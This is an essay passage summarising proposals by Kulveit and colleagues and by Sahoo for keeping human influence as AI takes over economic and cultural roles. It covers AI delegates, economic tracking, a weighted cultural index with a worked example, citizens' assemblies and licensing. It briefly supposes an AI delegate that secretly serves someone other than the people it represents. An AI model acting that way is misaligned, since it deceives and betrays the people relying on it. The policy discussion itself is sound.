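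Kulveit and colleagues propose giving people better tools for steering institutions that no longer need them. Voters could get faster and more representative ways of making decisions, laws could require AI systems to produce work that people can understand, and AI delegates could argue for people's interests at machine speed. The delegates would have to be aligned, since one that secretly served someone else would make matters worse. Direct democracy might also be more exposed to harmful changes in culture, so more voting may not always be better.

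None of this will help much if people can't tell that they are losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues want governments to track AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, along with the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes and the amount of money it spends without supervision. They also suggest watching how complicated laws become, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand them.

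Sahoo proposes a similar measure for culture:

index = *w*₁ × production + *w*₂ × selection + *w*₃ × participation + *w*₄ × diversity

Each of the index's four parts runs from 0 to 1, and the weights add up to 1. Production is the share of people's attention that goes to work made mainly by people. Selection is the share of decisions about which content to show that people meaningfully oversee. Participation is the share of social time that people spend with each other instead of with AI. Diversity compares the variety of AI-made culture with that of human culture. With equal weights and scores of 0.6, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8, the index would be about 0.63.

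Because the index is an average, it can hide a low score. In this example, software already makes most of the decisions about what people see, but the other scores keep the index fairly high. Sahoo partly solves this by requiring an official review whenever any of the four scores falls too far within a year. The diversity score can also stay high while human culture itself becomes more uniform, and Sahoo admits that regulators would then have to reset the baseline.

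Companies would also adapt to the index. Sahoo counts human oversight as meaningful only if people overrule the software often enough, so an editor who is short of overrides could swap a few songs at random to reach the threshold. Surveys of how people spend their time would be harder to manipulate, since a company can't easily change its users' answers.

Sahoo would let permanent citizens' assemblies set the weights and thresholds, and regulators would have to follow their decisions. Members would be drawn by lot, with places guaranteed for Indigenous communities and linguistic minorities. Because the assemblies would meet in 18-month cycles, which is slow compared with AI, companies would need permission before launching any new type of AI product that affects culture. Sahoo offers a proof that a new type of product does no cultural harm during this review, but it shows only that a product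 can't do harm before anyone is allowed to use it.

Requiring this kind of permission gives whoever grants it great power over culture. A body that can block a manipulative AI companion can also block a chatbot that satirises ministers. Kulveit and colleagues warn that governments would gain unprecedented power if they decided which forms of cultural expression were acceptable, just when they had less need of their citizens. Sahoo's assemblies would be harder for a government to control than a ministry, but Sahoo acknowledges that organised groups could capture them, and that official lists of a community's values could freeze a culture that its members are still arguing about.

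An assembly might also decide, after a fair debate, that its community wants more AI in its culture. Sahoo would respect the decision but keep the means to reverse it later. This would mean paying for human teachers, writers and musicians even while most people preferred AI, so that the community would still have someone to learn from if it changed its mind.
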